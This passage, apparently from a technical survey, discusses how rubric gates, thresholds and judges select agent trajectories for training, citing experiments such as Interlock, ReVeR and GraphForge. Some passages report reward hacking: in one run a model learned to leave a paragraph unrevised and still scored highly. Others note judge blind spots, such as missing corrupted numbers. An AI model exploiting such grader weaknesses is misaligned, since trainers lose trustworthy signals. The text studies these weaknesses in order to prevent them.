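The gated memo score still lets soft criteria decide much of the outcome. Hao, He and colleagues (2026), in *INTERLOCK*, rely mostly on gates. Their pipeline generates office tasks in which one decision affects several files, such as a payroll correction that must also appear in the accounts. A typical task has 17 source files and 30 criteria. An agent judge gives each required criterion a pass or a fail. The rule is:

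Accept the trajectory if it passes every required criterion and meets the quality threshold, if the task has one. Otherwise reject it.

The criteria do have weights, but a high score elsewhere never excuses a failed requirement.

One of their examples shows why they are so strict. A model had to plan vehicle charging for a campus, and its better attempt passed 41 of 44 criteria, or 93%. A 90% threshold would have let the plan into the training data. But nobody could have used the plan without reworking it, because it provided 462 kilowatt-hours for a group of vehicles that needed 612, left existing equipment out of the campus's peak load, and had a cost summary that did not match the rest of the plan.

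Passing every criterion doesn't guarantee a correct result either. In a payroll task, one attempt passed all 29 criteria, but Hao and colleagues found a tax error when they audited the files themselves. The attempt had withheld 19.5% from an off-cycle payment instead of 22%, which gave an employee $77.28 instead of $74.88. An acceptance rule based only on the criterion verdicts can't catch an error like this when every verdict is a pass.

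Interlock also calculates a partial score, which helps to diagnose failures but does not decide acceptance. It corrects two faults of the flat sum.

One fault is that a flat sum can give credit for work that rests on a mistake. If a memo has the wrong total and its summary sheet repeats it, a criterion that the two figures agree would still pass. Interlock's rubrics therefore record which criteria depend on others:

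credit for a criterion = its own verdict × the credit for each criterion it depends on

Verdicts are 1 or 0, so one failure removes the credit from everything that depends on it. In reinforcement learning, *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) addresses the same problem with a graph that uses probabilities instead of binary verdicts.

The other fault is that credit on minor criteria can offset a failure on an essential one. Interlock sorts criteria into groups and marks some criteria as essential. A group's score is the average credit of its criteria, or zero if any essential criterion in the group gets no credit. The total is the weighted average of the group scores.

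Suppose one group for the memo has four criteria: the total is correct (essential), the summary sheet shows the same total (which depends on the first), every item cites a document, and the memo names the currency. The memo fails only the first. A flat average would be 3/4. Removing credit for the second criterion, because it depends on the first, lowers the score to 2/4, and the failed essential criterion then lowers it to zero.

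The score also excludes any criterion that asks for a change the starting files already contained, so the model gets no credit for work it didn't do. Criteria that ask the model to preserve something still count.

The partial score would be a poor acceptance rule on its own. Critical groups can carry at most half the total weight, so a candidate could fail all of them and still score 0.5 if every other group was perfect.

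Hao and colleagues trained two models on their own accepted trajectories. The 27-billion-parameter model improved from 14.3% to 18.3% on AutomationBench, a set of 600 business tasks that programs can check, and both models improved on two other benchmarks of professional work. None of the training comparisons varied the acceptance rule, so they show that strictly selected trajectories can be useful, but not that they are better than trajectories selected by a threshold on partial credit.

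### What belongs in a gate

A requirement should be a gate if a candidate that breaks it is not worth imitating, however good the rest of it is. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* reserves gates for conditions that a software maintainer would not give up in exchange for anything else, such as leaving the project's own tests untouched. Only 14 of its 100 released tasks have gates.

A criterion can be important without being a gate. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) instruct their rubric-writing model to label a criterion a "hard rule" only if the request states an explicit, non-negotiable requirement, and to call other aspects of quality, such as depth and clarity, "principles". Words such as "must", "only" and "exactly" can justify a hard rule, but "maybe" and "if useful" can't. Factual accuracy is a hard rule if an error would make the whole answer worthless, as when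 a user asks for a software library and the recommended one doesn't exist.

By these standards, the ban on invented invoices is a gate. Explaining every discrepancy is the most important quality criterion, but it should stay soft because a memo that explains most discrepancies is still useful. The one-page limit is also soft, unless the user said the memo must not exceed one page.

The judge should also be able to decide each gate reliably, because one wrong verdict discards a good candidate, and the risk of this grows with the number of gates. Code can often help. In the single-turn tasks of *Bank-World*, all 25 criteria about required actions are mandatory, and each fails if its programmed check fails.

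Criteria that the task didn't ask for do much more damage as gates than as soft criteria. Asgari and colleagues tested model-written checks that rejected nearly all the correct security reports, because a report had to pass every check. As soft criteria with small weights, the unrequested criteria would have lowered those reports' scores without necessarily excluding them.

### The cost of many gates

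Even if every gate is justified and every verdict correct, few candidates may pass all the gates. Suppose a model meets each requirement 90% of the time, independently of the others. Then 73% of candidates would pass three gates, 35% would pass ten, and 4% would pass thirty. With thirty gates and five attempts per task, about four tasks in five would have no accepted candidate.

Real failures tend to occur together, so the losses are usually smaller than this. An agent that misreads one file, for example, may fail several criteria at once. In Interlock, each model's training set contained 8,957 of its 16,390 attempts, or 55%. But Hao and colleagues had kept only tasks on which both models succeeded at least once, so the share across all the tasks they generated must have been lower.

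Strict gates also discard good work. Interlock's trajectories average about 84,000 tokens, and one that fails a single criterion may consist mostly of sound reading and calculation. The trainer could repair the failed step, try the task again, or turn the gate into a soft criterion. Softening the gate keeps more examples, but some will contain the fault the gate was meant to exclude.

### Gates on whole groups

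Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Reasoning Optimization*, use gates to accept or reject all the candidates for a task together, and a separate reward to rank the candidates within an accepted group. The method is a form of reinforcement learning for tasks that have a reference answer but no automatic check, such as revising a paragraph of a scientific paper in response to reviewers.

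The reward measures how well the model's reasoning leads towards the reference answer. After the model has written its reasoning, the trainer calculates the probability the model gives to each token (a word or part of a word) of the reference. Most tokens are about equally predictable whatever the reasoning, so a plain average would hide the few whose probability depends on it. Xu and colleagues therefore give token j a weight proportional to e^(ωσⱼ), where σⱼ is the standard deviation of its probability across the candidates and ω controls how much extra weight the more variable tokens get.

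With this reward, some of the 16 candidates get a positive signal even if none is acceptable, because GRPO scores them relative to their group. In one run on paragraph revision, the model learned to leave the paragraph unchanged and still received high rewards.

To stop this, the starting model writes up to ten yes/no criteria for each task, using the reference answer, and checks that the reference meets all of them. A group of candidates must then pass two gates:

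- **Coverage:** for every criterion, at least one candidate in the group meets it.
- **Consistency:** each candidate in the top 25% by reward meets at least 60% of the criteria.

If a group fails either gate, the trainer ignores it for that step. The task stays in the training set, and the model tries it again later. These gates are much more lenient than Interlock's. The candidate with the highest reward in an accepted group can miss up to 40% of the criteria, and lower-ranked candidates can miss all of them.

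Xu and colleagues also tried adding a graded rubric score to the reward, with half the weight on each part. The table shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's, so 50 means no improvement:

| Training method | Paragraph revision | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric score as the reward | 55.9 | 53.4 |
| Reference-based reward | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| Equal mixture of the two | 54.6 | 52.1 |
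| Reference-based reward with group gates | 61.6 | 56.1 |
| The same, with uninformative tasks removed | 63.7 | 57.6 |

The mixture did worse than either of its parts. On paragraph revision, it also led the model to stop revising, because a graded score still allowed updates from confident answers that changed nothing. The paper compares the mixture with the full method in the last row, which also filters the tasks, so the comparison overstates the effect of the gates. Without the filter, the gates still beat the mixture by 7.0 and 4.0 points.

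The advantage of using the rubric as a gate may come partly from simpler criteria. The paper says both versions used the same rubrics, but it describes different procedures for them. For the graded score, GPT-5 wrote criteria with degrees of quality, further criteria came from the model's current answers, and GPT-4o scored each on a scale from 0 to 2. The gates used yes/no criteria that the starting model wrote and judged itself.

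The gates rejected 19.6% of groups on paragraph revision, 10.4% on medical questions and 7.2% on a task about legal contracts. Rejections became less frequent during training on the first two tasks but stayed fairly steady on the contracts. The gates also helped least on the contracts, raising the score only from 80.6 to 80.8. Contract answers have a fixed data format, and Xu and colleagues found it hard to write thorough yes/no criteria for them.

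On new tasks, the full method raised the share of criteria met from 46% to 81% for paragraph revision and from 52% to 78% for medical questions. The gates may not account for all of this improvement, because the criteria come from the reference answers and the reward also pushes the model towards those answers.

The experiment provides only indirect evidence about rejection sampling. It suggests that a rubric can be more useful for excluding failures than for ranking the remaining answers. But a trainer who selects individual examples would have to apply the gates to each candidate, because a group that passes can still include bad answers.

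### Hard rules that rank candidates

ReVeR, the system by Liu and Wang, also separates essential requirements from quality but doesn't reject candidates that break a hard rule. Its judge gives each hard rule 0 or 1 and each principle a whole number from 0 to 100. It can run Python programs to check things such as word counts. The score is

S = number of hard rules met + (sum of principle scores) / (101 × number of principles).

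Principles add at most 100/101 to the score, so a candidate that meets one more hard rule always ranks higher, however poor its other qualities. If we treat the memo's gates as hard rules and its quality share as the average principle score, A scores 3.59, B 2.99 and C 3.89. Without C, the trainer would choose A.

Unlike a gate, a combined score still picks a winner when every candidate breaks a hard rule. In one of Liu and Wang's examples, a user asks for a college recommendation in which the letter p appears at least 15 times. Neither of two responses names a college, but one has 16 p's and the other 13, so the first wins by 3.10 to 2.00. That ranking is reasonable, but a trainer who kept the best response for each prompt would add a recommendation without a college to the training set. The trainer should also require the response to meet every hard rule.

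ReVeR worked well for choosing among candidate answers. Liu and Wang drew 16 answers per prompt from a 7-billion-parameter model and selected the one ReVeR scored highest. This raised accuracy from 75.3% to 85.1% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and from 49.2% to 60.3% on the similar MulDimIF. The best competing reward model reached 81.4% and 55.2%, and a perfect selector would have reached 89.9% and 69.5%. Liu and Wang also trained the same model on pairs of good and bad answers chosen by ReVeR, which raised the model's average across several benchmarks from 53.9 to 57.9, compared with 55.5 for the best competitor.

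None of these comparisons tests the ranking rule separately from the trained judge and its Python tool. More direct evidence comes from pairs of answers where the better one is known. On the instruction-following part of RubricBench, ReVeR chose correctly in 75.8% of the pairs decided by hard rules, but in only 43.4% of those decided by principles. The pairs left to the principles are probably harder, since both answers meet the same number of hard rules. Across all the benchmarks, the better answer had the higher principle score in 58 to 59% of such ties, so these scores carry some information, but much less than the hard rules do.

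Liu and Wang also trained the rubric writer by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its rubric led the judge to the preferred answer. It got no reward for a tie, and graded principles break more ties than yes/no rules, so it began producing more principles. On instruction-following prompts, the share of hard rules fell from 66% to 53%. General qualities such as accuracy replaced some explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish. The rubrics agreed less with those written by experts, although the system's accuracy on the same prompts rose from 61.0% to 62.1%. A trainer who chose rubrics by that accuracy alone would prefer the new ones, but could then accept an answer in the wrong language because the rubric no longer had a hard rule against it.

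## Which candidates are kept for training

After grading, the trainer has several scored candidates for each task and must choose a training set from them. There are three common rules:

- Keep all: keep every candidate that passes.
- Best per task: keep the highest-scoring candidate for each task, whatever its score.
- Best above a threshold: keep the highest-scoring candidate for each task, but only if it clears the threshold.

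The three supplier memos had gated scores of 0.6 (A), 0 (B) and 0.9 (C). With a threshold of 0.5, the keep-all rule keeps A and C, and the other two rules keep only C. If the model had written only B, the best-per-task rule would put a memo with an invented invoice into the training set, while the other two would keep nothing.

Hao and colleagues use the keep-all rule in Interlock. In *RubricEM*, Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) do much the same for research agents, discarding teacher trajectories that break rules on format, tool use, citation or grounding and training on the rest. Meta trained Llama 2 on the best of several answers, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) note in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. RubricHub and GraphForge keep the best candidate if it scores above a threshold. A trainer can also choose between individual steps during an agent's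 run, as in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026).

### Easy and hard tasks

The choice of rule affects the size of the training set and how much of it comes from easy tasks. Suppose a model makes n attempts at a task and each passes the threshold independently with probability p. Keeping every passing attempt yields np examples on average, while keeping the best attempt regardless of its score always yields one. Keeping the best attempt only if it passes yields one example with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that at least one attempt passes.

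An invented set of 3,000 tasks, with five attempts at each, shows the difference:

| Examples from | Keep all | Best per task | Best above a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 easy tasks (p = 0.9) | 4,500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 medium tasks (p = 0.3) | 1,500 | 1,000 | 832 |
| 1,000 hard tasks (p = 0.05) | 250 | 1,000 | 226 |
| Total | 6,250 | 3,000 | 2,058 |
| Share from easy tasks | 72% | 33% | 49% |
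| Examples that fail the check | 0 | 942 | 0 |

Keep-all gives the largest training set, but nearly three quarters of it comes from tasks the model could already do. Keeping only the best candidate for each task covers all the tasks equally, but almost a third of the examples are failures, mostly on the hard tasks. Adding a threshold to this method removes the failures, but also removes most of the hard tasks.

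The choice of rule also changes what training optimizes. Davis and Recht's calculation shows that an accepted candidate for task x gives, on average, a step that raises log p(x). Keep-all retains np(x) such candidates for the task, and p(x) times the gradient of log p(x) is the gradient of p(x), so training on all of them raises the average pass probability. If every task had equal weight, training would instead raise the average of log p(x), and improving from 5% to 10% on a hard task would count as much as improving from 50% to 100% on an easier one. Keeping one accepted candidate per task optimizes something between these two averages, because many hard tasks have no accepted candidate.

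The choice of rule trades variety among solutions to the same task against balance across tasks. Keeping all accepted attempts can preserve several different solutions to a task, which is useful when a memo could reasonably take more than one form, but adds little if the attempts are nearly identical. Keeping one candidate per task loses the alternative solutions but stops a few easy tasks from dominating the training set.

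Some projects correct for this imbalance. For *3DCodeFactory*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a training set for agents that write code for 3D scenes. A trajectory qualifies if it scores at least 0.5 on every applicable measure, such as visual match and working controls, and averages at least 0.6. Each task gets up to six attempts to produce two qualifying trajectories, and the better one enters the training set. The 5,045 kept trajectories came from 13,312 completed attempts, or 2.6 per kept task, so most tasks must have stopped well before the sixth attempt. Stopping early on easy tasks leaves more of the budget for hard ones. Wang and colleagues also adjust visual scores for a task's estimated difficulty, because complex objects show more small shape errors and would otherwise fall below the threshold more often.

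*S1-VL* (2026) describes a model for scientific questions with images. Its developers sampled ten attempts per question, sent the hard questions (those with a pass rate below 0.4) to reinforcement learning, and chose 60,000 correct trajectories from the samples for supervised training.

When the trainer ranks a whole pool of candidates without regard to task, a cap on the number from each source can protect diversity. For *ZGCM-1* (2026), an open model for mathematics and search, the developers scored 277,298 programming trajectories that had no environment for running the code. They kept the top 30,000, with at most 800 from any one code repository. Without the cap, much of the training set could have come from one repository whose trajectories happened to suit the rubric.

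### Setting the threshold

A small change in the threshold can remove a large part of the data. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Everyday Bench*, measured this on a benchmark of 77 everyday tasks, such as planning trips and comparing products. A judge scores each part of the result from 1 to 5, and the weighted average becomes a percentage. A run normally passes if it reaches 85% overall and no part scores below 3. Huang and colleagues then recalculated the pass rates of 19 systems at other thresholds. The table shows five of the systems and the total, in percent:

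| System | 75% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.7 | 75.3 | 54.5 | 33.8 | 11.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 81.8 | 74.0 | 54.5 | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62.3 | 46.8 | 29.9 | 14.3 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 48.1 | 37.7 | 29.9 | 15.6 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.5, low reasoning effort | 22.1 | 14.3 | 10.4 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| All 19 systems | 53.9 | 44.1 | 31.7 | 18.4 | 7.4 |

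Raising the threshold from 75% to 95% would exclude 86% of the runs that had passed, and two of the systems would pass no tasks. It would also put GPT-5.6 Terra ahead of GPT-6 Luna, because Terra more often produces nearly perfect work. Luna leads by 14 points at 75%, the two are level at 85%, and Terra leads by 4 points at 95%.

The overall ranking is more stable than these examples suggest. Its rank correlation with the ranking at the 85% pass threshold stays at 0.94 or above for thresholds between 75% and 90%, and falls to 0.87 at 95%. Removing the minimum score for each part would let only five more of the 1,463 runs pass, because a run that reaches 85% overall rarely has a very weak part.

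Everyday Bench is an evaluation, but the same arithmetic applies to rejection sampling. When a trainer pools candidates from several models, raising the threshold reduces the amount of data and changes the share that comes from each model.

The effect of a score threshold can also depend on the judge. *Bagpiper* (2026), which presents a model for audio tasks, kept training examples whose average score on five rubric dimensions exceeded 3. This threshold kept about 75% of the pool with Qwen3-235B as the judge, but all of it with GPT-OSS-120B, which gave nearly every example a score close to 5.

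How strict a threshold is depends on the rubric. RubricHub's threshold of 0.6 is lower than GraphForge's 0.90, but it isn't necessarily more lenient, because RubricHub's hardened rubrics make high scores difficult to reach. A trainer therefore has to look at the distribution of scores, and at some candidates just above and below a possible threshold, before choosing one.

### How far best-of-n moves the data

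Choosing the best of n candidates changes the distribution of the training data by a limited amount, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the selected answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability after selection to its probability before. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose that no two answers have the same score, and that no single answer is at all probable. Let u be an answer's rank, from 0 for the model's worst answer to 1 for its best. A random answer is equally likely to have any rank. The best of n independent answers has rank u with density nuⁿ⁻¹, so selection multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u by nuⁿ⁻¹. The average of ln u over the selected answers is −1/n, which gives

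KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is an upper bound, although many papers had used it as an exact value for any model. They showed that it is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to produce the same answer twice among the n candidates. They also proved that the selected answer beats a fresh answer from the same model at most n/(n + 1) of the time, by the score used for selection.

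| Candidates per task | Upper bound on KL (nats) | Highest possible win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 6 | 0.96 | 86% |
| 12 | 1.57 | 92% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 99% |

The returns diminish quickly. Going from 4 candidates to 12 requires three times as much sampling and grading but adds less than one nat. Selecting the best of n candidates also makes any answer at most n times as probable. If one memo in a thousand mentions a subtle duplicate entry, at most 12 in a thousand will do so after best-of-12 selection, even with a perfect judge.

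But selection can make some answers very unlikely. Under best-of-4, an answer of median quality becomes half as likely as before, and under best-of-12 about 170 times less likely. The KL divergence in the opposite direction reflects this loss because it averages over the model's original answers. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds it by n − 1 − ln n, which is 1.6 nats for n = 4 and 8.5 for n = 12. Losing low-ranked answers helps if they are bad, but it reduces diversity if they are only written in a style the judge scores lower.

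With a pass/fail check, the true divergence can be far below the bound. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. The divergence never exceeds ln 2 (0.69 nats), however large n becomes, because selection can at most remove the bad output. The same limit applies to a check that half of all candidates pass, if the trainer picks at random among those that pass. Rubrics with only a few yes/no criteria also produce many ties, so the bound overstates how far selection with them shifts the data.

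A threshold has the opposite effect, because the formula assumes that every task contributes an example. If only 5% of the model's answers to a task clear the threshold, any answer the trainer keeps comes from that 5%, so the divergence for that task is at least ln 20, or 3.0 nats, even with n = 4. The threshold therefore shifts the data most on hard tasks, which rarely contribute an example.

The bound also measures distance from the model that wrote the candidates, so it doesn't show how far a teacher's candidates are from the student's own writing.

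### Separating the teacher from the selection

RubricHub's selection experiment used GPT-5.1 as a teacher. It wrote all the candidates, according to the training details, although the general description of the method has several models writing them. Li and colleagues sampled six answers per prompt and set the threshold at 0.6. After training on the 30,000 selected answers, the 14-billion-parameter student's HealthBench score rose from 22.8 to 44.4. This rise combines the effect of learning from a much stronger model with the effect of selecting that model's better answers.

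A second experiment helps to separate them. Li and colleagues varied the number of candidates per question from 1 to 12 and trained on the best one each time:

| | 1 candidate | 12 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rubric score of the chosen answers | 63.45 | 79.51 |
| HealthBench score after training | 43.61 | 48.81 |

With one candidate there is nothing to rank, so 43.61 is roughly the score the student reaches from the teacher's answers without selection. If the student was the 14-billion-parameter model, as the similar score in the main experiment suggests, the teacher's unranked answers added about 21 points and choosing the best of 12 added another 5. Selection would then account for about a fifth of the total gain and require twelve times as many teacher answers.

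The rubric score of the training data rose by 16 points, about three times as much as the HealthBench score. Some gap is likely, because the student can't reproduce everything in a better answer. The highest of 12 scores is also partly luck, because selecting it favours answers that the judge has overrated. HealthBench uses rubrics too, so the experiment doesn't show whether the improvement carries over to other kinds of evaluation.

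Kim, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *MetaCurate*, found a similar division in programming. They collected 4,286 trajectories from DeepSeek V4 Pro and trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 1,000 of them. Their filter combines fixed rules with rubric criteria, and a coding agent revises it until its rankings agree better with a judge's preferences between pairs of trajectories. The experiment also included 1,000 trajectories picked at random. A second pool held 17,220 trajectories from Nvidia's Nemotron data. The scores are percentages of tasks solved in SWE-bench Verified:

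| Training data | DeepSeek pool | Nemotron pool |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 53.9 | 53.9 |
| 1,000 random trajectories | 61.7 | 52.9 |
| Whole pool | 63.1 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 trajectories chosen by the filter | 64.0 | 56.5 |

On the DeepSeek pool, training on random trajectories raised the score by 7.8 points, and the filter added another 2.3, not much more than the reported uncertainty of 1.6 points on the random result. On the Nemotron pool, random trajectories did not help, and filtered ones scored 3.6 points higher than random ones. Selection may therefore matter more when the student learns little from the average trajectory. In both cases, 1,000 selected trajectories did at least as well as the whole pool, so the filter also saved training time.

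### GraphForge's comparison

Su and colleagues first trained a 35-billion-parameter model on GLM-5.2's trajectories. They then tested whether the model could learn from its own attempts, where a stronger teacher can't explain the result. They wrote 2,000 new tasks and sampled four attempts at each from the trained model. For each task, they kept the best attempt if it scored above 0.95. After they removed trajectories with faulty tool use or excessive length, 462 tasks (23%) remained, with one trajectory each.

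They then trained three copies of the model, choosing differently among the same candidates for the same 462 tasks:

- With pointers: the judge sees the full rubric, as in the first round.
- Without pointers: the judge sees the rubric text but not the pointers to source files or the checking instructions.
- Random: the trainer picks any eligible attempt.

The evaluation used three benchmarks. GDPVal consists of professional tasks from 44 occupations, Workspace-Bench-Lite requires agents to combine information from many files, and SpreadsheetBench II tests work on business spreadsheets. Each ran under two scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools. GDPVal scores are Elo ratings from pairwise comparisons, and the others run from 0 to 100. Changes from the model after its first round are in brackets:

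| Model | GDPVal, OpenHands | GDPVal, Codex | Workspace, Claude Code | Workspace, Codex | Spreadsheet, Claude Code | Spreadsheet, Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1260.6 | 1283.0 | 55.9 | 53.4 | 2.8 | 4.7 |
| After the first round | 1362.3 | 1384.4 | 59.7 | 60.0 | 19.3 | 18.7 |
| With pointers | 1369.5 (+7.2) | 1395.4 (+11.0) | 63.7 (+4.0) | 64.0 (+4.0) | 20.3 (+1.0) | 19.6 (+0.9) |
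| Without pointers | 1396.4 (+34.1) | 1409.7 (+25.3) | 62.2 (+2.5) | 61.7 (+1.7) | 17.5 (−1.8) | 18.7 (0.0) |
| Random | 1353.3 (−9.0) | 1374.9 (−9.5) | 60.8 (+1.1) | 62.8 (+2.8) | 19.0 (−0.3) | 15.6 (−3.1) |

Selection with pointers beats random selection in all six columns, which is the best evidence here that the rubric helps. In the four columns for Workspace-Bench-Lite and SpreadsheetBench II, the margin is 1.2 to 4.0 points.

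Su and colleagues describe random selection as "consistently the weakest arm", but in their own table it beats the judge without pointers on Workspace-Bench-Lite under Codex (62.8 against 61.7) and on SpreadsheetBench II under Claude Code (19.0 against 17.5). Only the judge with pointers consistently beats random selection.

The GDPVal results are better for the judge without pointers, but none of the differences is statistically significant. The largest gain, 34 Elo points, corresponds to winning about 55% of comparisons. With 220 tasks, the 95% interval around each rating is about ±50 points, and every interval for a difference from the earlier model includes zero.

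The other two benchmarks have no published intervals for these runs, but the random results give some idea of the noise. Training a model on random samples of its own output should leave it unchanged on average, at least at the first step, because the updates cancel out. The random selection here only approximates this, because every task had already produced at least one excellent attempt and the trainer had removed faulty trajectories. Scores after training on the random selection changed by between −3.1 and +2.8 points, and most of the differences between the two judges and random selection are no larger.

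The training was also light, with one pass over 462 examples at a peak learning rate one-twentieth of the first round's. A larger set might show clearer differences between the methods.

The comparison tests only how to choose among attempts at the same task. All three copies trained on the same 462 tasks, those where the judge with pointers had scored at least one attempt above 0.95, so the comparison can't show whether dropping the other 1,538 tasks helped or hurt. It probably understates the value of rejecting bad attempts, because a random attempt is more likely to be good on tasks where the model can score above 0.95 than on other tasks. Training a fourth copy on random attempts at 462 tasks drawn from all 2,000 would have measured the effect of the task filter.

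### Interlock's results

Hao and colleagues used the keep-all rule on a larger scale. Each of two models made five attempts at 3,278 tasks and trained on 8,957 of its own accepted trajectories, about 2.7 per task. Keeping only one trajectory per task would have cut the set by 63%. The researchers probably trimmed at least one set to match the other, since the two models are unlikely to have passed the same number of attempts. Each set contained about 154 million tokens of the model's reasoning, replies and tool calls, and each model made five passes over its set during training.

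The table compares the results with those of the original models and of models trained on trajectories from ClawGym, an existing public collection. JobBench covers 130 tasks from 35 occupations, half of them in an easier set, and Harvey LAB covers 1,251 legal tasks. GPT-5.5 judges both.

| Model and training | AutomationBench | JobBench Main | JobBench Easy | Harvey LAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, original | 14.33 | 14.11 | 54.46 | 73.96 |
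| Qwen3.6-27B, ClawGym | 9.00 | 11.82 | 48.01 | 75.03 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, Interlock | 18.33 | 18.46 | 61.10 | 77.85 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, original | 9.00 | 11.81 | 51.86 | 54.18 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, ClawGym | 5.17 | 6.25 | 40.66 | 54.97 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Interlock | 13.50 | 15.01 | 56.17 | 58.34 |

Both models improved on every benchmark, by 3.2 to 6.6 points, and no stronger model supplied the trajectories. The AutomationBench gains are especially useful evidence because programs grade that benchmark, so a language model's preferences can't affect the score. More agent training does not help by itself, since ClawGym lowered scores on AutomationBench and JobBench and raised them only slightly on Harvey LAB.

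Comparing Interlock with ClawGym doesn't isolate the effect of selection, because ClawGym's tasks are different and its trajectories are much shorter, averaging about 15,000 tokens against 84,000 for Interlock. That would require a model trained on 8,957 random attempts at Interlock's own tasks, whether they passed or failed. Without this comparison, the gains could come partly from practice on long office tasks. The experiment also doesn't compare keeping all trajectories with keeping one per task.

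Hao and colleagues tested how the variety of tasks affects training. They trained the 27-billion-parameter model on 8,957 trajectories each time, drawn from 16, 32, 64 or all 128 of their business and professional domains. Scores on all four measures rose with each increase in the number of domains. This suggests that, when the number of examples is fixed, it is better to cover more kinds of work before adding more solutions to the same tasks. They also compared two judges on the same pool of attempts and found that the choice of judge clearly affected the trained model.

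## Grading errors and what they do to the selected data

A trainer selects candidates by the judge's verdicts, some of which are wrong. A false accept is a bad candidate that the judge passes, and a false reject is a good one that it fails. The rate of each error depends partly on the kind of check. A fixed rule is a program that inspects the output. A text judge is a language model that grades using only its prompt, while an agent judge can also open files and run scripts.

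### Fixed rules

A fixed rule checks exact values and gives the same verdict every time. *OpenComputer* (2026), a project on agents that operate desktop software, compared fixed rules with a language-model judge on 120 finished runs that human annotators also graded. Both methods used the same checklist. The rules agreed with the humans on 97.3% of checklist items and the judge on 92.2%. The gap was wider for whole tasks, where the rules agreed with the humans on 113 of 120 and the judge on 95, because one wrong item can change the verdict on a task. The judge often had to rely on what was visible on the screen, while the rules read the application's state directly and could distinguish a finished task from one that only looked finished.

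The rules themselves can be wrong, especially if a language model writes them. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests scripts that models write to check agents' work. Scripts that failed every attempt at their task, good or bad, caused 88 to 96% of the false rejects, depending on which model wrote the scripts. In a further batch of 222 scripts, about a third rejected everything. In rejection sampling, a task with such a script contributes no examples, and the trainer may conclude that the model can't do the task. Running each script on a known good attempt would expose the fault.

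### Judges that read text

Li and colleagues compared language models with human graders on 940 RubricHub criteria. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.58 for a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.74 for one with 30 billion. It stayed between 0.74 and 0.80 for larger models, up to 235 billion parameters.

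Other tests had less favourable results. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested three language models on HealthBench and on RiceChem, a set of college chemistry answers with human verdicts. The models gave the right verdict 70 to 80% of the time on HealthBench and 76 to 79% on RiceChem. Grading the whole rubric in one call, which is much cheaper than one call per criterion, made no clear difference. But *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that grading several criteria together reduced accuracy for research and coding agents. The agents' long outputs are probably harder to check in one pass than a chemistry answer of about 120 words.

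Showing a judge examples of correct grading can improve its accuracy slightly. In *Autorubric*, an open-source grading framework, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) raised a judge's accuracy on RiceChem from 78.0% to 80.7% by showing it five graded answers. In earlier work, an older and much smaller model reached 86.8% after training on human verdicts, so a general-purpose judge isn't necessarily the best choice when labelled data exists.

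Text judges also do worse on some kinds of criteria than others. When Rao and Callison-Burch had two models grade the same research reports, the models disagreed on 28% of criteria about critical analysis, but on only 14 to 15% of those about listing items or covering a topic in depth. In a separate test on chatbot answers, the judge's scores averaged 0.17 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. A judge this lenient would put many mediocre candidates above a threshold.

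A reference answer makes grading easier. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that small, cheap judges gave exam answers the same scores as expensive ones if the rubric contained the official answer. The choice of judge explained only 0.2% of the variation in scores. Without the rubric, scores rose and the judges agreed less. These results show agreement among the judges, which is weaker evidence of accurate grading than agreement with human examiners. They are also limited to exams, where someone has already worked out the answer.

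### Agent judges

An agent judge is most useful when the evidence is in files. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment banking tasks, uses one to grade spreadsheets and presentations. The judge has the same software as the agent that did the work and a document explaining industry conventions. It matched bankers' verdicts on 88.2% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.76. Two bankers agreed on 84.6%, so the judge agreed with bankers about as often as they agreed with each other. Some of the judge's disagreements with them may therefore reflect human error or differences of opinion.

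*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) also found that, on 445 recorded attempts at command-line tasks, its agent judge predicted the official test results more accurately than the best text judge in the comparison. The agent judge saves its checks with the verdict, so a human can repeat them.

Access to files doesn't guarantee a careful check. Su and colleagues tested this in GraphForge by damaging the evidence that a criterion pointed to and then grading again:

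| Damage | Average change in that criterion's score |
|---|---|
| Deleted worksheet | −0.377 |
| Corrupted numbers | −0.022 |
| Corrupted rows | −0.018 |
| Corrupted citations | −0.013 |

The judge lowered its scores for a missing worksheet but hardly changed them for wrong numbers. The effect of corrupted numbers was barely larger than the background variation, which averaged 0.016 on criteria unrelated to the damage. Some corrupted cells might have been minor parts of a criterion, but Su and colleagues think an ideal judge would have caught them, and they attribute the failure to the limits of the judge model, GLM-5.2. GraphForge's threshold of 0.90 therefore offers little protection against a memo with the right structure and a wrong figure. The judge still has to compare the values even when it has pointers to the source files.

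### Sending each criterion to a suitable check

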